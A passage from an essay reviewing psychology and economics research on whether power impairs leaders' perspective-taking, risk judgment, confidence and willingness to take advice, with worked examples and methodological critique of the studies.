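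Three years after the forehead experiment, Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found the opposite effect. *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity* reports four studies, each with a different test of how accurately people assessed others. In the first, 76 people interacted in high-power or low-power positions. In the second, 134 people were primed with words related to high power, low power or neither. In the third, 96 people recalled a situation in which they had felt high or low power, or did a control task. Across the studies, people with high power were more accurate than people with low power. Feeling respected and proud explained part of the difference.

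The fourth study suggests why results might conflict. The researchers asked 157 people to identify with an egoistic, an empathic or a neutral style of leadership. Among those with power, the empathic group judged others more accurately than the egoistic group. A recall prime lets participants choose the memory, so some may recall looking after people and others ordering them around, which could push accuracy in opposite directions.

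These studies deserve the same suspicion as the ones they contradict. Two of the four used primes, the samples were small, and telling people to be empathic leaders gives them a strong hint about what the researchers hope to see. Still, the results show that findings in this literature were mixed even before the large replications.

*Power and Social Information Processing*, by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, reviews the evidence on both sides. It lists reasons to expect powerful people to read others less accurately. They may rely more on stereotypes, need others less, have too many subordinates to attend to each one, or be preoccupied with themselves. But it also gives reasons to expect the reverse. Reading people well improves a leader's chance of keeping the position, and it may also make people more likely to become leaders.

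Their review describes a meta-analysis that found no overall relationship between power and accuracy in judging what other people are like or how they feel, but did find that people with more power remembered more information about others. The meta-analysis combines studies of very different things, including experimental roles, social class, rank at work and dominant personality. It also includes both the 2006 and the 2009 experiments, so it is not an independent check on either. Even so, if power badly damaged people's ability to read others, the meta-analysis should have shown some overall deficit.

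In live interactions, unlike in standard tests, people whom researchers had put in the higher position judged their partners less accurately. Methodological problems leave this result in doubt. It is also hard to interpret, because if the head of the school fails to notice that the trainee is unhappy, she may have read him badly, or he may have hidden it well. Tests that use photographs avoid this second problem because the people pictured aren't reacting to the viewer.

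### Unable to see, or not looking?

People can make the same mistake because they lack the ability to avoid it or because they lack the motive. If the head of the school doesn't realise that the trainee is miserable, she may have lost some capacity to read faces, or she may not have looked closely. One way to find out which is to give her a reason to look closely. If she then does as well as anyone else, she had the ability all along.

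In 2001, Overbeck and Park directed powerful participants towards goals that required attention to people. Those participants stereotyped others less, and distinguished between individuals better, than participants with little power. Guinote's theory that power strengthens whatever goal is foremost at the time predicts this result. A general loss of ability wouldn't explain it, because an instruction to pay attention wouldn't restore a lost ability.

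Research on anger is consistent with this. According to Schmid Mast and colleagues, people who hold power illegitimately identify anger in others faster than people who hold it legitimately. Both groups have power, but those whose position is insecure have more to lose by missing a warning such as a subordinate's anger, so they have a stronger motive to notice it.

Motivation may also affect how people respond to suffering. In a 2008 experiment, students listened to partners tell distressing stories (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Students with a higher sense of power felt less distress and compassion, and had less desire to form a relationship with their partner. They may have understood the stories perfectly well and been less moved by them, so the result doesn't show that they misunderstood. Inzlicht, one of the researchers behind the motor resonance study, likewise told The Varsity that everyone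 has the mental capacity for empathy, but whether they use it depends on motivation.

The emotion experiment from 2006 is the main evidence for inability, because the researchers asked participants directly what each face expressed, and those who had recalled having power still made more mistakes. But naming the emotion in 24 pictures takes some effort, and people who felt powerful may have tried less hard. Paying participants for each correct answer would help separate the two explanations. If the high-power group then did as well as the others, lack of effort would be the likely cause.

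Powerful people may have less motive to take others' perspectives without being indifferent to them. Kellogg Insight suggests that they may do it less to save attention for their most important tasks. A head with sixty teachers can't think about each of them as carefully as a trainee can think about one head. She may also judge others' feelings by her own, as powerful people tend to do according to the review by Schmid Mast and colleagues. If she is cheerful, she may assume that the trainee is too. This shortcut saves time and works well when her staff feel as she does, but it fails when their situation differs from hers.

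Researchers have not established that power makes people worse at perspective-taking in general, and the best-known demonstrations have done badly in replications. If power does cause some deficit, the evidence overall favours lack of motivation over lack of ability as the explanation. But short experiments can't rule out that lack of motivation leads to lack of ability over time. A manager who has had no reason for fifteen years to wonder what her staff think may get worse at working it out, even when she tries.

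A lack of motive can still do harm. The head could find out how the trainee is if she had a reason to ask, but his unhappiness can't prompt her to ask until she notices it. Kellogg Insight therefore recommends making leaders feel more responsible for their subordinates and holding them accountable, which would give them a reason to look before anything has obviously gone wrong.

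## Risk, optimism and the illusion of control

A leader can misjudge her plans as well as her staff, and here too the same behaviour can come from a mistake or from indifference. Psychologists who expect power to cause mistakes about risk usually propose that it makes a person more optimistic and gives her a stronger feeling of control. She then overestimates her chance of success, so a risk she would once have turned down looks acceptable.

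Suppose a chief executive can spend $50 million on a new product that will bring in $100 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The true chance of success is 0.4, so on average the product would bring in $40 million and lose the company $10 million. But she thinks the chance is 0.55, so she expects it to bring in $55 million and make a profit of $5 million, and she approves it. The project breaks even at a chance of 0.5, so overestimating the chance by slightly more than 0.1 is enough to lead her to the wrong decision. If she approved twenty projects like this, she would expect to make $100 million but would lose $200 million on average.

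Another chief executive might approve the same project knowing that its chance of success is only 0.4. Perhaps she enjoys a gamble, or perhaps a success would make her reputation while shareholders would bear the losses from a failure. Her decision may be bad for the company, but she isn't mistaken about the odds. Someone trying to stop the project should be able to change an optimist's mind with evidence that only four in ten similar products succeeded, but this chief executive already knows that.

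A powerful person's optimism isn't always a mistake either, because she often has more control than other people. A chief executive, unlike a junior manager, can move her best engineers to the project and double its advertising. If that raises the chance of success to 0.55, she is right to approve it. To show that power distorts judgment, researchers have to show that it makes people overestimate their chances or feel in control of something nobody can influence.

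### Does power make people optimistic about risk?

Anderson and Galinsky (2006), in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, reported five studies of the link between optimism and risk. In the first two, people who generally felt powerful and people primed with power perceived risks more optimistically. In the third, the researchers primed participants with power without their awareness and described the options as either gains or losses. Power and wording independently affected how much risk people preferred, so feeling powerful doesn't seem to have protected people from being swayed by the wording.

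The other two studies were about riskier behaviour. People primed to feel powerful were more inclined to have unprotected sex, though the study presumably relied on what they said they would do, since researchers can't observe this in a laboratory. In a face-to-face negotiation, people with a higher sense of power revealed more about what they wanted. This can help both sides find a deal, but the other side can also exploit it.

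Anderson and Galinsky found that optimism about the risks statistically accounted for the link between power and risk-taking, while people's belief in their own abilities did not. This supports the idea that powerful people take risks because the risks look smaller to them, but it doesn't show that they underestimate the risks. Someone who feels powerless may overestimate a danger, in which case a more optimistic person may be closer to the truth. Showing that power makes people misjudge risk would require comparing their estimates with the actual odds.

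The effect was also weaker when powerful people felt responsible. A chief executive may therefore examine the product more carefully when thinking about the employees who would lose their jobs if it failed. A press release on Newswise extended the findings to heads of state and chief executives, but the participants were students, who would rarely have had that kind of responsibility.

Khademi and colleagues, who compared a recall prime with real control over lottery tickets, used two paid tasks that help separate a taste for risk from optimism. In one, participants chose between a fixed sum and a lottery that gave them an even chance of winning $7 or nothing. The fixed sum rose in 25-cent steps, and the researchers recorded the amount at which each person began to prefer it. Since participants knew the odds, this task mostly measures how much they like risk. In the other task, they inflated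 ten digital balloons. Each pump earned a point, but if a balloon burst, they lost that balloon's points. The balloons burst after different numbers of pumps, so an optimist might keep pumping for longer even if she liked risk no more than anyone else.

Power made almost no difference in either task. People in the control groups began to prefer the fixed sum at $2.64 on average, and power raised this by about one cent. Power also raised the average number of pumps, which was nearly 19, by about a quarter of a pump. The margins of error allow for effects of up to about 0.12 standard deviations, which would be small.

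The balloon result is harder to reconcile with the proposed chain, because optimism could have influenced the choice and apparently didn't. Control over a few lottery tickets may be too trivial to make anyone optimistic, but that wouldn't explain why the prime also had no significant effect on the balloon task. Much of the evidence for the chain comes from primes like this one.

Power might also affect risk-taking without distorting people's estimates of their chances. Tyler Sabey, whose meta-analysis linked power to behaviour mostly through feeling, says in a 2026 article from the W. P. Carey School of Business that people who feel powerful are more inclined to take risks. If feeling is the main reason, the chief executive might approve her product because she is in high spirits, without deciding that its chance of success is 0.55. But high spirits could also raise her estimate. To find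 out which happens, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they choose, and check whether those who take more risks expect to succeed more often.

### Rolling the die

Dice are useful for studying the illusion of control because having power doesn't help anyone control a roll. In *Illusory Control* (2009), Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues asked each of 38 people to recall having power, recall lacking it or write about something neutral. They then offered participants money for correctly predicting the roll of a die and let them choose whether to roll it themselves or have someone else do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll it, compared with 69% of the neutral group and 58% of those who had recalled lacking power.

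The neutral group makes this experiment more informative than most on power, but with 38 people in three groups, the difference between 100% and 69% is only about four people. Participants also lost nothing by choosing to roll the die themselves. Their chance of being right was one in six either way, so they could roll it for fun without believing that they had any influence over the result. Those who had just written about being in charge may also have thought that the experimenter expected them to take the die. The experiment would be much better evidence of a false belief if participants had been willing to pay to roll the die, or had put their chance of success above one in six.

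Fast and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they assigned participants to be managers or subordinates. Managers felt more control over outcomes they could not influence, and this feeling statistically accounted for their greater optimism. This is in slight tension with Anderson and Galinsky's finding that belief in one's own abilities did not explain risk-taking. The two findings can be reconciled, because a person might feel that events will go her way without thinking she is especially skilled at anything.

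The evidence for illusory control is therefore suggestive but limited. The die experiment rightly uses an outcome that nobody controls and includes the right comparison, but it relies on a recall prime and very few people. Researchers would need to repeat it with far more participants, and with a choice that has real consequences for them, before it could strongly support any conclusion.

### What happens when people could lose their power

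Even if power makes people optimistic, it may not make them take more risks when failure could cost them their position. Maner, Gailliot and colleagues (2007), in *Does Power Promote Riskier or More Conservative Decision Making?*, found that the effect depended on how much people wanted power. In their first experiment, giving participants power increased risk-taking among those who cared little about power, but reduced it among those who wanted it. The second experiment suggests that those who wanted power were protecting it, because they were cautious when they could lose it and took more risk when it was secure.

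This exception may apply to most real leaders, since few people become head of a government or a large company without wanting to. It may also help explain why experiments on volunteers often find small average effects, since bolder and more cautious participants would cancel each other out. But it doesn't explain the balloon task very well, because the participants who controlled lottery tickets had already handed them out and had no power left to protect.

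The project example shows why job security matters. Suppose the chief executive still puts the chance of success at 55%, but the board will dismiss her if the product fails. If keeping her job is worth as much to her as $20 million of the company's money, a 45% chance of losing it counts as a cost of $9 million. That turns an expected profit of $5 million into a loss of $4 million, so she rejects the project. Her estimate is just as wrong, but the fear of dismissal keeps her from acting on it. If her job were secure, she would approve the project.

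Insecurity is a crude safeguard, because it would also stop her from approving a project that really did have a 0.55 chance of success. It can even push her to approve a bad project. Suppose the board will dismiss her unless she produces a success, and her job is worth $30 million to her. A failed product then leaves her no worse off, while a successful one saves her job. Even if she knows that the true chance of success is 0.4, the prospect of keeping her job adds $12 million to the project's value for her. That outweighs the company's expected loss of $10 million, so she has good reason to take a gamble that is bad for everyone else.

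Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011) ran four studies for *Something to lose and nothing to gain* and found that powerful people took more risks when their position was unstable than when it was stable. Among people without power the pattern was reversed, and those stuck at the bottom took more risks than those who might move up. The researchers emphasised the stress of having power that one might lose, or of having none and no prospect of getting any.

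The two teams asked somewhat different questions, which may explain why their findings seem to directly contradict each other. Maner and colleagues separated people who wanted power from those who didn't, while Jordan and colleagues predicted how people in unstable positions would behave in general. It may also matter whether people think a risk threatens their position or might rescue it, as in the two versions of the project. I would expect a minister who is comfortably ahead before an election to be cautious, and one who is twenty points behind to be reckless.

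Leaders who can't be removed have one less reason to hesitate before acting on an inaccurate belief. A founder who holds most of the voting shares in her company doesn't need to worry that the board will dismiss her, and the owner of the online shop who closes customers' accounts has no board. This security doesn't necessarily make their beliefs less accurate, but if the people around them don't give them another reason to hesitate, they will act on the inaccurate ones.

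### Chief executives who bet on themselves

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, judged whether chief executives were overconfident by what they did with their own money, since asking them is unlikely to work. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If a chief executive can buy shares for $20 when the market price is $50, she can exercise her options, sell the shares and make $30 on each. Most of her income and reputation already depend on the company, so if she is at all cautious, she should usually do this before the options expire and invest the money elsewhere.

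Some chief executives repeatedly waited until the last moment to exercise their stock options, even when the share price was high enough that a cautious person would have exercised them sooner. Malmendier and Tate took this as a sign that these executives overestimated how well the company would do under their leadership. They typically made less money than if they had exercised the options earlier and diversified.

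In a sample of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher when the chief executive was overconfident by this measure. If an ordinary chief executive had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15% chance. Investors also reacted worse to overconfident chief executives' acquisitions. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.12% when the chief executive was not overconfident.

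Overconfidence doesn't always lead to more acquisitions, though. A chief executive who overestimates her own company will think that investors undervalue its shares and that banks charge it too much interest. If she has to raise money from them, she may give up a worthwhile acquisition. Consistent with this, Malmendier and Tate found that the difference in acquisitions between overconfident and other chief executives was largest in companies with plenty of money of their own, which didn't need outside funding.

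Their evidence also helps distinguish misjudging risk from liking it. A chief executive who enjoyed risk might hold on to her options and make more acquisitions, but she would have no obvious reason to prefer paying in cash or to buy companies in unrelated industries, since that usually spreads risk. One who knew good news about the company that investors didn't might also keep her options, but she should then have profited from waiting. One who wanted to expand the company at the shareholders' expense would be unlikely to keep so much of her own wealth in it. Overconfidence explains the whole pattern better than these alternatives.

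As a second test, Malmendier and Tate searched the business press for articles that called chief executives "confident" or "optimistic", and for others that used words such as "cautious", "frugal" or "steady". Chief executives described as confident were more likely to hold on to their options. The main results on acquisitions were similar with this measure, which is different enough from the first that the two are unlikely to share the same flaw.

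None of this shows that being chief executive made these people overconfident, because everyone in the sample already had the job and was compared only with other chief executives. Boards may prefer confident candidates, perhaps for good reasons, since Malmendier and Tate acknowledge that overconfidence can encourage entrepreneurship and offset excessive caution. Some of their measures allow a chief executive's classification to change over time, but a change during someone's tenure could come from a run of good results or from getting older. To separate the effect of holding the job from the effect of who gets chosen for it, researchers would need to know how the same people invested before they were promoted. The study does show how expensive overconfidence can be in someone who has a large company's money to spend.

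Hayward and Hambrick (1997) come slightly closer to the question of how holding office affects judgment, though Malmendier and Tate describe their measures of hubris as indirect. They studied 106 large acquisitions and asked why some buyers paid so much more than the market price. If a company's shares are worth $100 million and the buyer pays $140 million, the premium is 40%, and the buyer has to add at least $40 million in value to break even. Premiums were higher when the buyer's own company had recently done well, when the media had recently praised its chief executive, and when the chief executive scored higher on a measure of self-importance. These links were stronger when the board had many insiders or when the chief executive also chaired it.

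Chief executives experience recent success and flattering articles while in office, so this pattern fits the idea that the job inflates people's confidence. If the same person paid higher premiums after a good year than after a bad one, that would be harder to explain by the selection of confident people for the job. But Hayward and Hambrick compared acquisitions by different companies, and a successful company may pay more because it has more money or because it can get more out of the business it buys. They didn't measure what the chief executives believed, so their study can't establish that the executives had become overconfident, let alone that power was the cause.

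### Elected politicians and bad choices

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the kind of decision problems that psychologists give to students, and compared their answers with those of non-politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors.

They were more likely, for example, to persist with a failing course of action because they had already invested in it. Suppose the chief executive's $50 million product has failed, and another $50 million would buy a second attempt with the same chance of success. The first $50 million is gone whatever she does, so the second attempt is as bad an investment as the first, with an expected loss of $10 million. Someone who continues so as not to waste the first $50 million is misjudging what is at stake, not just showing a taste for risk.

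The politicians' willingness to take risks also depended strongly on wording. People tend to prefer a safe option when they think about what they could gain and to gamble when they think about what they could lose, even if the outcomes are identical. A minister might choose a cautious health programme when her officials describe the options by how many patients would be saved, and a risky one when they describe the same options by how many would die. Their wording may influence the decision more than her own attitude to risk does.

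The politicians also stuck more closely than other people to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that power consistently pushes people towards bold action. The politicians might have feared losing the next election, which would fit Maner and colleagues' finding that people who want power become cautious when they could lose it. But a reluctance to admit that an earlier decision was wrong could also explain both sticking with the status quo and putting more money into a failing project.

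Sheffer and colleagues tested people who were already in office, so they can't separate these explanations. Voters or parties may favour candidates who never back down, and a few years of being attacked for every change of mind may teach others to do the same. Comparing candidates who narrowly won their first election with those who narrowly lost would come closer to an answer, especially if researchers tested both groups before the vote and again several years later.

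## Confidence and the weight the powerful give to advice

An overconfident leader can still reach a good decision if she listens to someone who knows better. The chief executive in the earlier example puts her product's chance of success at 0.55, above the 0.5 it needs to break even. Suppose her finance director thinks the chance is only 0.35. If she averages the two estimates, she gets 0.45 and will turn the product down. If she moves only a tenth of the way towards his estimate, she gets 0.53 and will approve it.

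Psychologists measure how far people move with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and then give a final answer. Someone who first says 100, sees 140 and settles on 110 has moved 10 of the 40 units towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the advice, and 1 that she had adopted it completely.

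### What it costs to discount advice

Combining two estimates helps because one person sometimes guesses too high when the other guesses too low, so their errors partly cancel. Suppose that the chief executive and her adviser are equally accurate, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If each has a typical error of 1 (the square root of the average squared error) and she gives the advice a weight of w, her typical error becomes √((1 − w)² + w²). Equal weighting cuts her error to 0.71. A weight of 0.25 cuts it to 0.79, and a weight of 0.1 only to 0.91.

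She therefore gets about 70% of the benefit of averaging if she is moderately stubborn and gives advice a weight of 0.25, but only about a third of it if she almost ignores advice and gives it a weight of 0.1.

Equal weighting is wrong when one person is much more accurate than the other. On the same assumptions, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is her squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If his typical error is half of hers, she should give his estimate a weight of 0.8. If it is three times hers, the best weight is 0.1, and averaging would be worse than ignoring him because it would make her typical error 1.58 times as large. She should also ignore him if his estimate contains no information that hers lacks, for example because he heard her figure and is repeating it slightly wrong.

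Giving advice little weight isn't a mistake in itself. A surgeon is right to ignore a visitor's opinion about an operation. But people often can't tell whether they or their advisers are more accurate, so See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, treat averaging the two opinions as a sensible strategy. They note that most people, with or without power, give advice much less weight than averaging would. The question is whether power lowers that weight further.

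### Coworkers, tuition fees and jars of coins

See and colleagues proposed that power makes people surer of their own judgments, so they feel less need for anyone else's. They first tested this on 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom were still working full-time. The participants rated their own confidence and their power at work, such as their say over pay and hiring. On average, four coworkers rated how open each participant was to changing decisions in response to other people's input.

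Coworkers rated people who said they had more power slightly lower on taking advice, but the correlation was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. The correlation became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person and whether they considered the person a good leader. Even then, someone whose power was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.06 points lower on a six-point scale. The number of people who reported to a participant was unrelated to taking advice.

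This is weak evidence that power makes people listen less, though the survey left out the people who may be most likely to notice, those who reported to the participant. The researchers used ratings only from peers and team members, and a manager may listen carefully to her equals but ignore her staff.

The next study measured behaviour by asking sixty-three students to estimate the tuition fees at seven American universities and rate their confidence. They then saw figures that supposedly came from another student but were the correct answers, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. The average weight of advice was 0.45. Students who generally felt more powerful gave the advice less weight, with a correlation of −0.33. They were also more confident in their first estimates, although those estimates were no more accurate than other students'. But confidence may make students feel powerful,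 so this doesn't show that power made anyone confident.

To test cause and effect, See and colleagues asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. The participants then wrote about having power, lacking power or, in a neutral group, everything they had eaten in the past three days. Next, they rated their confidence and saw an adviser's estimates, which were again correct. Because the participants had already made their estimates, the writing could affect only how they felt about those estimates and what they did next.

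| Group | Confidence (out of 7) | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | 3.90 | 0.28 |
| Neutral | 3.96 | 0.26 |
| High power | 4.32 | 0.19 |

This is the best experiment on the subject because it has a neutral group and a task with a correct answer. The neutral group behaved almost exactly like the low-power group, which suggests that having power, rather than lacking it, caused the difference. The experiment also ran online, which rules out experimenters' expectations as the cause.

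The evidence that confidence explains the effect is less convincing. If power lowered the weight of advice mainly by raising confidence, most of the effect should disappear once researchers account for confidence. In the coin experiment, doing so reduced the standardised effect only from −0.16 to −0.14. Confidence seems to explain part of the effect, but most of it must have come from something else. See and colleagues also tested whether people's tendency to take others' perspectives could explain the effect, and found that it could not.

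### Did the powerful end up less accurate?

In the coin experiment, anyone who took more advice was bound to do better, because the advice was always correct. See and colleagues therefore ran a final experiment with 126 students, in which the advice was earlier students' real estimates of tuition fees, some good and some bad. Students who had written about having power gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had written about lacking it. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the other group.

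See and colleagues describe the high-power group as significantly less accurate, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if power had no effect. They have stronger evidence that the high-power group made worse use of the advice. If everyone had averaged their own estimates with the adviser's, the high-power group's errors would have been $1,542 smaller and the low-power group's $498 smaller. A difference that large between the groups would rarely arise by chance alone.

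The gap in accuracy also looks too big to be explained by the difference in how much weight the groups gave to advice. If people's own estimates and the advice were equally accurate and independent, giving advice a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.25 should increase the typical error by about 5%, but the powerful group's errors were 14% larger. Chance probably explains some of the gap, and small differences in the groups' first estimates may too.

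Both groups became surer of their answers after they saw the advice, even the powerful group, which had mostly disregarded it. See and colleagues speculate that people with little power felt surer because they had used the advice, and people with power because they had stuck to their own answers. If so, a leader who consults many people without changing their own mind may end up more confident than before.

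### Treating experts as rivals

Discounting an expert's advice is harder to justify than discounting a stranger's. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments testing whether people who feel powerful discount experts anyway. In the first, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs and earned a dollar for each guess within ten pounds of the truth. After writing about having power, lacking it or going to the supermarket, they saw another person's guesses and could revise their own. The other person's guesses were within 5% of the true weight, so copying them would earn the dollar whenever the person in the photograph weighed less than 200 pounds.

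Students who had written about power ignored the advice completely on 66% of their guesses, compared with 34% for the supermarket group and 26% for the low-power group. These figures matter because people can reach the same average weight of advice in different ways. Someone with an average weight of 0.25 might always move a quarter of the way toward the advice, or might ignore half her advisers and move halfway toward the others. The second habit leads to a larger typical error, 0.87 instead of 0.79.

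In another of the experiments, 199 participants learned that their adviser had been either average or among the top 5% of performers in an earlier session. Low-power participants ignored the average adviser on 31% of their guesses and the expert on only 7%. High-power participants ignored the average adviser on 53% and the expert on 56%. They could remember afterwards how good the expert was, but it made no difference to how much they listened.

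Tost and colleagues think that an expert threatens a powerful person's standing, so she competes with the expert and becomes more confident in the process. Among people with an expert adviser, the high-power group scored 5.70 out of 7 for competitiveness and the low-power group scored 4.32. With an average adviser, the two groups scored about the same. But the researchers measured competitiveness after the final guesses, so having just rejected an expert's opinion might have put people in a competitive mood. The researchers also asked whether competing would be enjoyable, not whether participants wanted to beat their adviser.

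The last experiment dealt with part of this problem. All 202 participants wrote about having power, and then learned that they would later either cooperate or compete with their adviser. Those who expected to compete ignored the expert on 39% of their guesses, compared with 15% for those who expected to cooperate. People who feel powerful can evidently recognise expertise and use it when they have no reason to see the expert as a rival. A chief executive might therefore listen to an outside engineer but resist the same advice from a deputy who wants her job.

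These effects are suspiciously large. In Tost and colleagues' experiment with jars of coins, the average weight of advice was 0.14 in the high-power group and 0.63 in the low-power group. See and colleagues used a similar task and essay, and found a gap about a fifth as large. Paying students for accuracy and running the experiment in person may explain some of the difference, but a gap as large as the one Tost and colleagues found is a lot to expect from writing four or five sentences.

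Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino, one of this paper's three authors, committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a website that publishes unvetted answers from her co-authors about the origin of the data in their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four of these experiments. Her involvement is not evidence that anything is wrong with this paper, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on the results until other researchers have replicated them with new data.

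### Betting on one's own knowledge

Overconfidence can be costly even when there is no advice to ignore. *Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments on this. People who felt powerful overestimated how accurate their knowledge was and lost money betting on it.

Bets are a better test than the die experiment, in which participants risked nothing by choosing to roll. But someone who enjoys gambling might also place a losing bet, so researchers need to know how well people expect to do.

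In their final experiment, See and colleagues asked students how many of their seven estimates were within $2,000 of the truth. Before seeing any advice, students who had written about having power overestimated the number by 2.63 on average, and those who had written about lacking it by 1.80. Power seems to have made an existing error worse, since the students who felt powerless were also far too optimistic.

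Of the five experiments by Fast and colleagues, three used a recall prime, one measured people's power at work, and one assigned people to high-power or low-power roles. Power at work predicted overconfidence only when people were thinking about their access to power. If this is right, a director might be overconfident in a meeting she chairs but not at a pub quiz, and someone constantly reminded of her authority would be at greater risk of overconfidence than someone who rarely thinks about it.

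### Power as responsibility or as opportunity

People with power think about it in different ways. A head teacher might see her control of the budget mainly as a chance to build the school she wants, or mainly as a duty to the people her mistakes would hurt. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, tested whether people who see their power as a responsibility take more advice.

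They began by asking the subordinates of 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel how well their supervisors took advice. Overall, supervisors who felt more powerful took neither more nor less advice. But among those who felt powerful, the ones who saw their power as an opportunity took less advice than the ones who saw it as a responsibility.

The lack of an overall link in the coworker survey doesn't refute See and colleagues. With 49 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and the survey's was much smaller. But a sample this small is also a poor basis for the more complicated finding about how supervisors see their power, especially since the analysis adjusted for many other characteristics.

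De Wit and colleagues then ran an experiment with 217 people in Chile and the Netherlands who held powerful positions at work. They described how their position gave them power and estimated the cost of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and an American business degree. Next, one group wrote about a time when their power had felt like a responsibility, another about a time when it had given them opportunities, and a control group about their last working day. Finally, all the participants saw estimates that supposedly came from experts, such as a travel company employee, and could revise their own.

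The responsibility group gave the experts more weight than the opportunity group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. It also gave them more weight than the control group did, but that difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The opportunity and control groups didn't differ reliably either. De Wit and colleagues infer that powerful people think of power as an opportunity unless something prompts them to do otherwise. They may be right, but the lack of a reliable difference between these two groups is weak evidence that they were thinking the same way.

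In the last study, 75 people, mostly students, each worked with a partner who was secretly part of the research team. The researchers told each participant that they had done better on a first task and would therefore be team captain, with the final say on the team's answers and on how to split a possible €25 bonus. Some read a description of the role that stressed the captain's freedom, others read one that stressed the captain's responsibility, and a control group read only that the captain made the final decisions. The partner then gave advice by webcam and explained her reasons.

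Captains who had read about their responsibilities took more advice than the other two groups. Among the women, who made up most of the sample, the average weight given to advice was 0.74 in the responsibility group, 0.64 in the opportunity group and 0.59 in the control group. The responsibility group also rated the advice as more valuable, but was no less confident than the others, so people may be able to listen without doubting themselves if they think the adviser has something to offer.

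Across the three studies, people who saw power as a responsibility took more advice than people who saw it as an opportunity, by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.71). This means that a randomly chosen person from the first group would take more advice than one from the second about 62% of the time. Part of this difference could be a demand effect, since people who have just read that their decisions have important consequences for a teammate may guess that they should listen to her.

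It may not take much to make people see power as a responsibility. In *A matter of focus*, Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017) asked 76 students to write about something good that had happened either to themselves or to someone they knew. The students then imagined organising a big sports event and making decisions that affected the athletes. Those who had written about someone else felt more responsible (6.99 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.36) but saw about as many opportunities in the role as the others did. The researchers didn't measure advice-taking, so we don't yet know whether this shift in attention would make anyone listen more. Unlike a board's demands for explanations, a feeling of responsibility may also fade after a year in the job.

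### How much depends on the recall prime

The four papers on confidence and advice contain 16 studies between them, and 10 of these used a recall prime:

| | Recall prime | Measured power | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tost and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| De Wit and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The evidence on advice is weaker than this table suggests. De Wit and colleagues gave everyone in their assigned-role study power, so they could compare different ways of seeing power but not having power with lacking it. The assigned-role experiment by Fast and colleagues compared high with low power, but it measured overconfidence. In these papers, every experiment that randomly gave some people more power than others and then measured how much weight they gave to advice used a recall prime.

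Recall primes performed poorly when other researchers repeated the best-known experiments on perspective-taking, so there is reason to doubt them here too. They may be somewhat more trustworthy in studies of advice, because it is harder for participants to guess how power is supposed to affect the way they revise an estimate of the coins in a jar than how it is supposed to affect their willingness to take risks. But a participant who has just written about being in charge and then rates her own confidence may well see the connection.

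Studies of people who hold power in real jobs give the claim little support. In the coworker survey, people with more power took only slightly less advice, and the supervisors studied by De Wit and colleagues showed no overall link between power and taking advice. Such studies also can't show whether taking less advice is a mistake. A manager who has spent ten years in her industry may discount a new colleague's opinion because she knows more. In the laboratory studies, people weren't given power because they were good at guessing the value of coins.

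Even if the coin experiment by See and colleagues is right, power has a modest effect. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, the neutral group's weight of 0.26 on advice would make the typical error 0.78 times that of a single estimate, and the high-power group's weight of 0.19 would make it 0.83 times. Power would make errors about 7% larger. Ordinary reluctance to take advice has a larger effect, since even the neutral group's errors would be about 11% larger than if they had averaged the two estimates. An extra 7% could still matter a lot for someone who makes hundreds of large decisions, but it is far from the effect of ignoring advice altogether.

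A better test would give some participants real control over other people's rewards, as Khademi and colleagues did with lottery tickets, and then offer everyone the same advice. It should also vary who gives the advice. In most of these experiments, the estimate came from a stranger who had nothing to lose by disagreeing. But a chief executive gets much of her advice from people whose pay she controls, and she can't weigh objections they keep to themselves.

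## What others tell the powerful, and who can refuse them

A leader's decisions can get worse even if she hasn't changed. The chief executive turned her product down when she averaged her own estimate of 0.55 with her finance director's 0.35. But suppose he knows she likes the product, so he tells her 0.5 instead. The average is now 0.525, just above the break-even point, so she approves the product.

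Her weight of advice is 0.5, higher than almost anyone's in the experiments on coins and tuition fees. Listening more doesn't help her, because the advice already contained the error.

### Why subordinates echo the boss

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains this behaviour without assuming that bosses are vain or employees cowardly. The firm wants the finance director to research his estimate properly, but nobody can see how hard he works, and the product's prospects may not become clear for years. The chief executive can compare his figure with her own impression. Since both are trying to estimate the same thing, a careful figure will usually be closer to hers than a careless one, so the firm pays him more when they agree. This works well if he has no idea what she thinks, because his best way of matching her is then to find the truth.

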